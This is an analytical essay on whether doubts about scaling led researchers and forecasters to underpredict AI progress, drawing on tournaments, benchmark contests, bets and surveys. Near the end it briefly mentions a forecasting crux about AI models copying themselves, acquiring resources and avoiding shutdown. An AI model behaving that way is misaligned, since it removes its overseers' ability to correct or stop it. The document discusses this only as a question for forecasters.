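Predictions without dates are harder to use. In early 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text, however large, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because text doesn't explain such things. A claim like this can be shown to be false, but no particular year can confirm it. Chatbots now answer such questions easily, which counts against his claim if it was about the answers models give. He could reply that current models also train on images, that his own example is now part of the text on the internet, or that a correct answer doesn't show understanding. We can't tell from any of this when he expected an AI system of any kind to get the answer right.

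### Sorting the predictions

These are ten of the predictions that we can score, now or later:

| Prediction | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2018: a conversational agent with long-term context | Deployed in 2025 | About right |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up points | Before 2032 | Too slow, unless remote help disqualifies Waymo |
| Brooks, 2018: no robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Before 2028 | Very likely right |
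| Marcus, 2022: no Level 5 cars from Tesla | By end of 2023 | Right |
| Marcus, 2022: AI manages fewer than three of five tasks | 2029 | Open |
| Marcus, 2024: no AI smarter than any human | By end of 2025 | Right |
| Brundage, 2024: AI manages at least eight of ten tasks | By end of 2027 | Open |
| Todd, 2025: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath | End of 2026 | Much too slow |
| Kurzweil, 2002: a computer passes a demanding Turing test | By 2029 | Open |
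| Cotra, 2020: even odds of transformative AI | Around 2050 | Open |

The next table sorts the forecasters by whether they doubted scaling and whether their predictions were slow. A prediction that has come due counts as "slow" if progress was faster than predicted, and an open one does if the forecaster did not expect the target to be reached by about 2030.

| | Slow forecast | Fast forecast |
|---|---|---|
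| **Doubted scaling** | Marcus on the 2029 tasks; Brooks on driverless taxis | Ben Goertzel on human-level AI |
| **Expected much from scaling or computing power** | Cotra on transformative AI; Todd on mathematics | Kurzweil, Legg and Musk on human-level AI |

Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, has long worked on systems that combine several approaches. In 2024 he thought human-level AI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years, but he didn't expect language models to get there alone. One reader of Marcus's letter wrote that AGI would "definitely" arrive by 2029, but through cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind, rather than deep learning.

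François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, may belong in the same cell. He was known for disputing optimistic forecasts, but Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) reports that his timelines had shortened. Researchers had made progress on what he saw as the main obstacles, such as models' weakness at recalling and applying what they had already learned. Doubters who think something specific is missing should shorten their timelines when researchers start to develop it. Vox doesn't give Chollet's new date, so we can't score his forecast.

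Forecasters can also expect fast progress on one task and slow progress on another. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that people will broadly acknowledge that language models are reaching a plateau, but also that by the end of 2027 AI will beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before. That is close to one of the tasks Brundage needs AI to do.

The rows of the table are also rough. Kurzweil expected researchers to learn from detailed study of the brain as well as from faster computers, so he wasn't predicting that the neural networks of 2002 would be enough. Todd's forecasts were slow compared with the outcome, but they would look fast compared with other people's, since he was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel.

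### Do the newer methods count as scaling?

Doubters can reasonably argue that progress since 2022 doesn't prove them wrong, because developers did more than make GPT-3 bigger. Developers also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, let models try many solutions, and connected them to search engines, code interpreters and proof checkers. In a February 2025 commentary for Fortune, Marcus argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI.

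Marcus (2026) made a related point in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, after OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026. He complained that the company hadn't explained its procedure, the system's architecture or how often it failed. The system might be a real step toward AGI, he wrote, or just a "clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" that would work only where software can check the answers. (Synthetic data is computer-generated training material.) OpenAI's results are correct either way, but without these details nobody outside the company can tell how much of the success came from scale.

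Believers use the word "scaling" more broadly than doubters do. Todd was proud of having called agents "the next stage of scaling". If scaling means keeping the basic method the same, it excludes inventing a new kind of training but includes later spending a hundred times more on that training. The doubters' strict claim is that the methods of 2022 would not be enough however large the models became. That may well be true, but nobody has tested it, because companies improved their methods and increased their spending at the same time.

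One commenter on frontpage argued that coding agents are already the kind of hybrid Marcus has recommended for years. The neural network generates proposed actions, and ordinary software runs the code and checks the result. The commenter thought Marcus might object that a language model still does the central reasoning. If so, they disagree about which part of the system deserves the credit rather than what it contains.

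Brooks's list has a similar problem. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He considers the prediction correct because of large language models, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. But he says in the same review that developers build these models from deep learning networks, so a stricter judge would say the prediction has not yet come true.

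The doubters' reply supports their claims about methods but not their forecasts. Marcus's list covers what "AI" will be able to do in 2029, whatever its design. If AI manages three of the tasks with reinforcement learning and a proof checker, he will have been wrong about the date even if he was right about the method. Reinforcement learning and tools would then be the missing ideas that arrived in time, so doubters who defended their low p this way would have to admit that their b was too low.

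In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI started solving Millennium Prize problems. He objects to people who once denied that AI could do such things, now say that nobody ever denied it, and then name some new feat that would really change their minds. That criticism doesn't apply to someone who wrote down a list in 2022 and still stands by it.

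### Why famous quotations can't measure the connection

Several people have scored collections of public predictions, and their conclusions depend heavily on which predictions they chose. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" ones. By September 2026, five of its eleven predictions had come due, and only one was right. The correct one was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too early, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress over roughly the same period. Both findings can be right, because predictions of very early dates attract attention, while a panel also includes the views of quieter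 people.

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* covers 2,218 testable claims from the 474 newsletter posts that Marcus, a sceptic, had published since May 2022. The programmer davegoldblatt collected the claims and scored them with help from Claude and ChatGPT, using the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims the models could check, and he did best when he criticised specific technical weaknesses.

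This is weak evidence about his forecasts. On frontpage, davegoldblatt conceded that no person had verified the scores and that using language models to judge claims about language models was circular. The two models also disagreed on borderline cases. Many of the claims describe existing faults, such as security weaknesses, and someone can be right about those while badly misjudging what the next model will do. The scoring also predates that autumn's mathematical results.

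*Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a review by Luu, was much more critical of a different sceptic. It found that Zitron, a commentator on the technology industry, had been wrong on "roughly everything". But Zitron isn't a researcher, and some of his predictions were about business. In late 2024, for example, he called Meta a dying company, and its revenue then grew by 22% in 2025. Luu also checked Kurzweil's predictions and found that 7% had come true, whereas Kurzweil's admirers put the figure at 86% for the same predictions. People who quote Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 as an example of foresight are choosing it from a long list that includes many failures.

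Quotations chosen after the event can even make beliefs and forecasts look connected when they aren't. Suppose that 50 of 100 doubters and 50 of 100 believers predicted slower progress than occurred, so doubt had no connection to being too slow. Suppose also that people remember 40% of the doubters who were too slow and 40% of the believers who weren't, because both make good stories, but only 4% of everyone else. Then 20 of the 22 remembered doubters would have been too slow, compared with 2 of the 22 remembered believers.

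| | Too slow | Not too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Doubters | 50, of whom people remember 20 | 50, of whom people remember 2 |
| Believers | 50, of whom people remember 2 | 50, of whom people remember 20 |

Among the people we remember, 20 of the 22 doubters predicted progress that was too slow, compared with 2 of the 22 believers. That gives a correlation of about 0.82, although the true correlation is zero. The table of real forecasters in this section has the opposite problem, because a search for exceptions will usually find some. Its examples in all four cells show that each combination exists, but not how common it is.

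A better study would choose the people before looking at what they predicted. It could start with everyone who gave an invited talk at the main machine learning and natural language processing conferences between 2015 and 2021, and search everything they published or said in public before the end of 2021. One group of readers would judge each person's view of scaling with the dates hidden. A second group would see only the forecasts and score them against what happened. The study would also report how many people never gave a date, since people who give dates may be unusually confident or fond of arguments.

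Each person should count once, however many predictions they made. Marcus has published far more predictions than most researchers, but they all come from one set of beliefs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, the study would need about 85 people with both a clear view on scaling and a forecast whose date has passed. If one speaker in four met both conditions, the study would have to start with about 340 speakers.

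## Did forecasters without such a theory also predict too slowly?

If skepticism about scaling were the main cause of underprediction, people without it should have forecast much better, but the evidence suggests they didn't. Superforecasters had no theory of language to defend, yet in 2022 they expected slower AI progress than specialists did. Some people who took the prospect of powerful AI very seriously also gave low odds to things AI soon achieved. The comparison is imperfect because nobody recorded what most of these forecasters thought about scaling, and the superforecasters may have adopted experts' doubts.

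### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, beginning while Michael and colleagues were still surveying language researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading other teams' forecasts. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

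Three of the questions were about scores on tests for AI systems. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth question was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

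| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they still thought an Olympiad gold was very unlikely.

Giving the actual score a small probability isn't always a mistake, since many scores are possible and a good forecaster has to allow for most of them. But the scores on all three tests were much higher than people had expected, so the errors were in the same direction. We also shouldn't count these as four separate failures, because better language models raised several scores at once, and one misjudgement about the models could have made every forecast wrong.

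Both groups' forecasts were best for QuALITY, the test most like ordinary reading, and worst for the Olympiad. If doubts about language understanding were responsible for the errors, we might expect the QuALITY forecasts to be the worst. The comparison is rough, because some outcomes were harder to foresee than others, and many people who doubted scaling thought it wouldn't produce reasoning either.

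The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their slow AI forecasts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

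The experts were more hopeful than the superforecasters about both AI and these climate technologies, but this made their forecasts better only for AI. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to expect more of it. If so, the AI experts may have done better partly because they were enthusiasts, not only because they knew more.

The superforecasters weren't poor forecasters in general. They were about as accurate as the experts across the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

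### Did the experts believe in scaling?

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained in an interview how it found the experts (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organisers approached people in universities, companies and think tanks, and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which were experts. Karger called the result a convenience sample. Its members had closer ties to effective altruism than a broader group of experts would have, and may have been younger than the people we usually think of as experts.

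One invitation, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. It called for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and offered them between $2,000 and $10,000 for three or four months of part-time forecasting. It included an endorsement from Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement.

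There seems to be no published record of whether these experts thought scaling would be enough. They probably had more faith in it than the language researchers did, since people who worry about AI often do so because they expect current methods to go far. In Field's later survey, AI safety researchers had the most faith in existing methods, though only about seven of them seem to have answered. If the tournament's experts leaned toward scaling, that may have helped them do better than the superforecasters, but they still expected slower progress than occurred.

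Karger described an analysis that offers a rough test within the tournament. In their written discussions, participants who worried less about AI tended to be more confident that scaling would slow down, in some cases because of regulation or limits on data. The institute compared the third of participants who thought AI most dangerous with the third who thought it least dangerous, and found little difference in their median short-term forecasts. If the less worried group had stronger doubts about scaling, those doubts hardly affected what they expected in the next few years. But Karger warned that this account of the discussions came from research assistants' summaries of a very large body of text, so we don't know how many people in each group had such doubts.

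Participants also forecast how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024. Superforecasters expected about $35 million and experts about $65 million. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024 that both figures would prove too low. Doubt about scaling could have contributed to this error, because someone who thinks larger models won't work much better has little reason to expect companies to pay for them. But someone who believed in scaling could have made the same mistake by underestimating how much money investors had.

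Low expectations about computing power lead to late dates even if scaling works. Cotra's model, which produced the 2050 forecast in the previous section, assumes that methods similar to existing ones would succeed with enough computing power. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that using superforecasters' figures for some of the model's inputs gave only a 3% chance that enough computing power for transformative AI would be attainable by 2030. In the first section's formula, these superforecasters had a low value for *a* (the chance that sufficient methods deliver in time), whatever they thought about *p*.

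The superforecasters' 50% date for advanced AI was 2060, the same as machine learning researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The tournament's experts gave 2046. The definitions differ, so the match between superforecasters and researchers may be a coincidence, but the superforecasters weren't expecting much faster progress than the researchers.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

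Generalists had already underestimated language models a year before the tournament. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best AI scores on four tests for the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. These were the first year's results:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
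|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely. Forecasters were much closer on the two vision tests, and were slightly too optimistic about one of them. We would expect this pattern if they had specific doubts about language models, but also if they had no such doubts and failed to foresee one big advance.

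The MATH result did depend on a single advance. On the day the forecasts fell due, Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. The best score before that was about 7%, so if Google had waited another day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters would still have been too low for June 2023, when they expected 21% and the actual score was 69.6%.

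The forecasters may not have tried very hard. Between 60 and 70 people shared a $5,000 prize pool for each test, or about $20 per person for each year's forecast. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a 25% chance that it would be higher than the score Minerva reached in 2022.

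Machine learning researchers may have expected even slower progress than generalist forecasters did. In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected a score as high as 52% on MATH by 2025, and he thought the typical researcher expected less progress than he did. When his group released the test, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. If Steinhardt was right about his colleagues, this is what we would expect if researchers' theories lowered their forecasts. However, he was relying on conversations, because researchers hadn't registered forecasts in advance.

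The order was different a year later. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself highest, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally the Hypermind forecasters. The tournament's forecasts were for 2024, so he had to judge them partly against Metaculus forecasts. Sarma and colleagues conclude that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but nobody had scored any researchers' forecasts in the first. Steinhardt points out that experts who choose to register a forecast may be better informed than their colleagues, and that they probably take more care than people do in casual conversation.

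Some of the generalists' mistakes seem to come from gaps in their knowledge of recent research. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt had already worked out that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%, without any new ideas or larger models.

In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Steinhardt attributed this to their failure to predict Minerva, which came out at about the time those forecasts were due. He noted that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time. The superforecasters' later forecasts were much higher, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. Any doubts they had about language models were evidently not firm enough to keep a new result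 from changing their forecasts.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argued about how suddenly AI would advance. They had trouble finding a disagreement that events would settle soon. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold in at least one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky had given at least 16%.

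Christiano accepted in 2025 that he had lost. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, had said only that his probability was above 16%. That number was better than Christiano's but also low for something that happened. Before the outcome was known, Christiano had invited him to state a higher probability so that he could claim more credit if he turned out to be right.

Neither man's forecast came from a belief that neural networks can't understand language. Christiano thought they were both optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and wrote that the result wouldn't bear much on "deep facts about intelligence". He based his estimate on past problems and the scores needed for medals. He also noted that there was almost no trend to extrapolate and that companies had invested little in the area. He thought silver or bronze much more likely than gold, but still gave it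 only about a 20% chance.

Christiano's 8% was close to the 8.6% that the tournament's experts gave a few months later. One reader of his post thought that most people in deep learning would give a figure above 16%. Christiano replied that most academics in AI would probably agree with him, though he wasn't sure. Neither had survey evidence, but if both guesses were right, people who worked with neural networks expected faster progress than the rest of the field, which would give some support to the idea that theory affects forecasts.

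A single bet is weak evidence about either forecaster. Christiano had given a gold medal an 8% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 16%, so Christiano calculated that a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to his own. Another reader thought even this was far too much, because neither of them had put much effort into the question.

### The forecasts for 2025

More recent forecasts have sometimes been much closer. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the best AI scores at the end of that year in a survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

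| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Most of these forecasters expected rapid progress, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. AI Digest had recruited them through X and its newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. They didn't state their views on scaling, though few people who expected HLMI so soon can have thought it needed ideas that would take a long time to find.

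These respondents may have forecast well because their task was easier, rather than because they had stopped doubting AI. They were looking only about a year ahead, whereas the tournament's participants had to look two or three years ahead. The respondents could also see each test's latest score, and while the survey was open, some of them saw OpenAI's o3 model raise the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%.

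The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before that announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The overall median was nearly perfect partly because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. Even a group that expected HLMI very soon underestimated progress in mathematics until they saw the new result.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate. Their accuracy score averaged −0.014 across the five tests, compared with 0.059 for the later group (higher is better). If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI to be far away, because they think the tests are a poor measure of general ability.

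The respondents' largest underestimate was of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. They expected $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew nearly fivefold, which shows that even people who expect rapid progress can forecast too slowly if they extend an old trend just as growth speeds up.

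Experts on the LEAP panel, surveyed in November and December 2025, did worse at forecasting AI scores on a hard programming test. Their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) was 14% in 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts had forecast. A reader pointed out that the model had solved only five of 15 problems, so the score measures ability imprecisely. LEAP's experts may have predicted slower progress than AI Digest's readers because more of them doubted language models, but the two groups also made forecasts about different tests and differed in many other ways.

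### Could generalists have borrowed the doubt?

Generalist forecasters read what experts write. Hypermind's forecasters, for example, combine expert opinions with past trends and how often similar things have happened. If researchers' theories made them sceptical about language models, generalists could have absorbed that scepticism without knowing the arguments behind it. In that case, comparing generalists with researchers would understate how much theory mattered.

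After Michael and colleagues published their survey, at least one forecaster wrote that they had moved somewhat against short timelines because only 17% of respondents believed in scaling. That finding seemed to conflict with an argument for short timelines the forecaster had been considering, which held that about a trillion times more computing power would be enough for transformative AI without major new ideas.

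The forecaster may have read more doubt about scaling into the survey than its respondents had expressed. Someone could reject the survey's very strong statement about scaling and still expect scaling to transform the economy. The forecaster also noted that most respondents saw recent large-scale work as a significant step toward AGI. The forecaster didn't say how many years they had added to their forecast, or whether they had changed their mind about any particular test.

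One example shows that researchers' doubts can spread, but not that they spread widely enough to explain the generalists' errors. The 17% figure can't explain the earliest errors, because the Hypermind forecasters made their predictions in August 2021 and Christiano and Yudkowsky made theirs that November, months before the survey began. These forecasters could have encountered similar doubts elsewhere, since Bender and Koller and other critics had already published theirs.

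In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters expected more progress on MATH than Steinhardt did, and probably more than most machine learning researchers did, so they can't simply have copied the researchers' views. But they might have started with a higher forecast and lowered it because experts were sceptical.

In the tournament, superforecasters worked in teams with experts who expected faster progress than they did. If the superforecasters had deferred to these experts, their AI forecasts should have moved closer to the experts'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and rewards for sharing good arguments. But that finding mainly concerns long-term risks, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people had answered the short-term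 questions at both the start and the end to measure whether the groups converged. The superforecasters may also have trusted outside researchers more than teammates they thought worried too much about AI.

The tournament's participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. Someone could search the explanations of the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY forecasts to find out how often superforecasters cited researchers who doubted language models, and whether the superforecasters who cited them gave lower forecasts. Better still, researchers could run an experiment in which they show the 17% result to a random half of a group of generalists, ask everyone to forecast results on the same AI tests, and compare the two halves' forecasts.

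## Do the beliefs cause the forecasts, or do both have another cause?

Even if people who doubted scaling forecast slower progress, their doubt may not have been the reason. Slow progress could have caused the doubt, something else could have caused both, or both could be what people on one side of an argument tend to say. No study separates these possibilities, because none has followed the same people's beliefs and forecasts closely enough over time. Indirect evidence makes it unlikely that differences in location, gender or job are the main cause, and suggests that many researchers judged neural networks partly by outdated results.

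### Four explanations

Each explanation leads us to expect something different:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Theory drives the forecast | People who change their minds about scaling then change their dates, mainly for capabilities the theory covers |
| Watching progress drives the theory | A surprising result changes people's views on what neural networks can do, even if they hear no new argument |
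| A third factor drives both | Doubters and believers who are alike in that factor give similar dates, and persuading someone about scaling leaves their dates alone |
| Both answers express loyalty to a camp | Answers follow what each side is known to think, and the link weakens when people have a strong reason to be accurate |

All four could be true of one person. A researcher might learn as a student that language needs explicit structure, see early neural networks fail, and make friends who agree, and each experience might contribute to a forecast of slow progress.

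The average forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while doubts about scaling seem to have remained common. This is hard to reconcile with any explanation in which theoretical beliefs and forecasts have to change together.

### Opinions about companies and carbon

In the 2022 survey of language researchers, opinions about scaling correlated with values. The strongest correlation that Michael and colleagues report between different parts of the survey (+0.43) is between thinking that the field focuses too much on scale and thinking that private firms have too much influence on the field. The first opinion also correlated with concern about the carbon footprint of large models (+0.38).

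Ordinary reasoning could produce both correlations. Private firms build most of the largest models, and training them uses a lot of energy, so someone who worries about either has a reason to want less scaling. That person could still expect scaling to work extremely well.

The belief that scaling would solve practically any important problem had a weaker connection to complaints about the focus on scale. That pair isn't among the 20 strongest correlations, so its correlation can be no larger than 0.28. Respondents who complained about scale were therefore expressing a view about companies at least as much as a view about what scaling could do. (So few people accepted the strong claim for scaling that its correlations may be low for that reason alone.)

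A link between logically unrelated opinions would be a better sign of loyalty to a camp. People who were concerned about carbon emissions were less likely to think that a model trained on images as well as text could understand language (−0.28), although a model's electricity use has no bearing on what it understands. Loyalty to a camp or a general distrust of the technology industry could explain this. But someone who thinks a model understands very little may also think its emissions bring little benefit, and so be more concerned about them.

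Field found a similar mixture of facts and values. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AI systems 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who thought we should never build AGI rated it 1.8. Loyalty might explain the gap, but anyone who believes we can always turn off such systems also has a good reason to be less afraid of building AGI.

Michael and colleagues warn that their results may reflect something "between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". A respondent might answer based on how popular they think a view is, or because they associate a statement with a camp they like or dislike. This could have exaggerated doubts about scaling. Respondents thought nearly half of their colleagues would accept the strong claim, so some who were unsure may have disagreed to push back.

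People arguing about AI seldom present the dispute as one about values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies the root disagreements in debates about existential risk from AI. About 40% concerned causal models (views of how one thing leads to another), 26% concerned forecasts and 19% concerned facts, leaving about 15% for values and definitions together. This is some evidence against the loyalty explanation, though people may argue about causes when they disagree for another reason.

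### Location and gender

In the 2022 survey, 61% of respondents in the United States and 31% in Europe thought a text-only model could understand language, as did 58% of men and 37% of women. Women were more likely than men to think that some important problems would need explicit linguistic structure (65% versus 42%).

Researchers' opinions of language models rarely determine their gender or which continent they live on, so these differences must come from gender and location themselves, or from things that go with them. For instance, American researchers may know more people at the companies that build large models, or European departments may teach more linguistics. Michael and colleagues also recruited partly through their own networks, which may have reached different kinds of people in different places.

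Even so, location, gender and job can't explain much of the connection between beliefs. No demographic correlation in the survey was larger than 0.25 in size. In the largest, people in industry were less likely to think that private firms have too much influence. If one factor had a correlation of 0.25 with each of two opinions, and nothing else connected them, the opinions would have a correlation of only 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. The correlation between believing that text-only models could understand language and believing that linguistic structure was necessary was −0.38. To produce that, we would need about six unrelated factors, each as strong as the strongest one in the survey.

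A common cause would have to affect forecasts as well as beliefs. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey found little sign that gender or region affected forecasts, though its results were imprecise. If there is a stronger common cause, it is probably something neither survey measured, such as temperament, training or a general sense of how fast the world changes.

### Doubts based on old results

Researchers may have come to doubt neural networks by watching them fail, which is a sensible way to form an opinion if the failures are recent. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers in natural language processing often described their best systems as much less capable than they were.

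In one of his examples, two researchers in 2017 added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test called SQuAD, which fooled many of the best systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 39 on one altered version, while a system from 2019 scored 69. Other researchers kept citing the 2017 result as though it described current neural networks.

Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and the median gap between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model with a nearly identical architecture, scored 96%. Someone who read only about BERT could have concluded that such networks were incapable of common sense, even though DeBERTa had already passed the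 test.

Out-of-date evidence can make forecast dates too late even when theoretical beliefs play no part. A forecaster who judges the speed of progress correctly but thinks three-year-old results are current will predict every milestone three years too late. That is a serious error when predicting a test score two years ahead, but a small one when predicting HLMI for 2060.

Bowman thought the field's norms were partly responsible for exaggerated claims of failure, because reviewers had learned to challenge exaggerated claims of success but were less careful about the opposite error. He also warned that stressing a system's weaknesses to discourage companies from using it harmfully would backfire, because a company that can see its system working will stop listening to people who say it doesn't. Any researchers who did this let their values shape what they said about capabilities, whatever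 they privately believed.

Theory also plays a part in Bowman's account, mostly because researchers misread it. He accepted Bender and Koller's argument under some definitions of meaning, but pointed out that it has no implications for how well a model will do on tasks that involve only text. Several papers nevertheless cited it as if it did. One used it to justify a new way of training text-only models, although no such method could help if the argument is right. Such misreadings could have lowered researchers' forecasts.

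Bowman chose his examples to make a case, so they don't show how common the problem was, and he didn't ask anyone for a forecast. He acknowledged that hype was still a real problem, and that it is rational to be very sceptical of a good test score when earlier ones have repeatedly led to disappointment.

### Does relying on one big theory make forecasts worse?

A forecaster's way of reasoning may matter more than which theory they believe. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. He called people "hedgehogs" if they interpreted the world through one favourite theory, and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and tolerated uncertainty. Foxes were usually more accurate, though neither group beat simple statistical rules (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political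 judgment*).

This should apply to believers in scaling as much as to doubters, because De Freitas's faith in scale and the claim that language requires explicit structure are each one big idea. Long Now (2007), summarizing a talk by Tetlock, reports that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists.

Tetlock's result also can't explain why AI forecasts were mostly too slow. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong, the average hedgehog forecast was very close to the average fox forecast, so relying on one theory made individuals less accurate without pushing the whole group in one direction. For forecasts to be too slow overall, hedgehogs who doubted scaling would have to far outnumber those who believed in it. That may have been true of language researchers in 2022, but most of them seem to have held a mixture of views, which makes them more like foxes.

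Foxes did better on average over thousands of forecasts about many subjects. The success of large neural networks is closer to a single event, and hedgehogs are occasionally very right about single events. People who had committed entirely to scaling could look brilliant after GPT-3 without having a better way of forecasting. Being a generalist doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI either, since superforecasters did worse than AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

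Tetlock also recorded how hedgehogs defended failed predictions. Some said the event had almost happened, or that it hadn't happened yet. A believer in scaling who expected AGI too early can say the same, and a doubter can say AI succeeded only because developers changed the method. Either defence may be correct, but both let the theory survive a failed forecast. If people often defend their theories this way, those theories can't just be summaries of the progress they have seen.

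### An attempt to find what would change minds

We could learn more about what a forecast depends on by finding out what would change it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the 11 concerned participants were all experts.

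They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which were mostly questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant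 would become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly more, while a no would narrow it to about 19.

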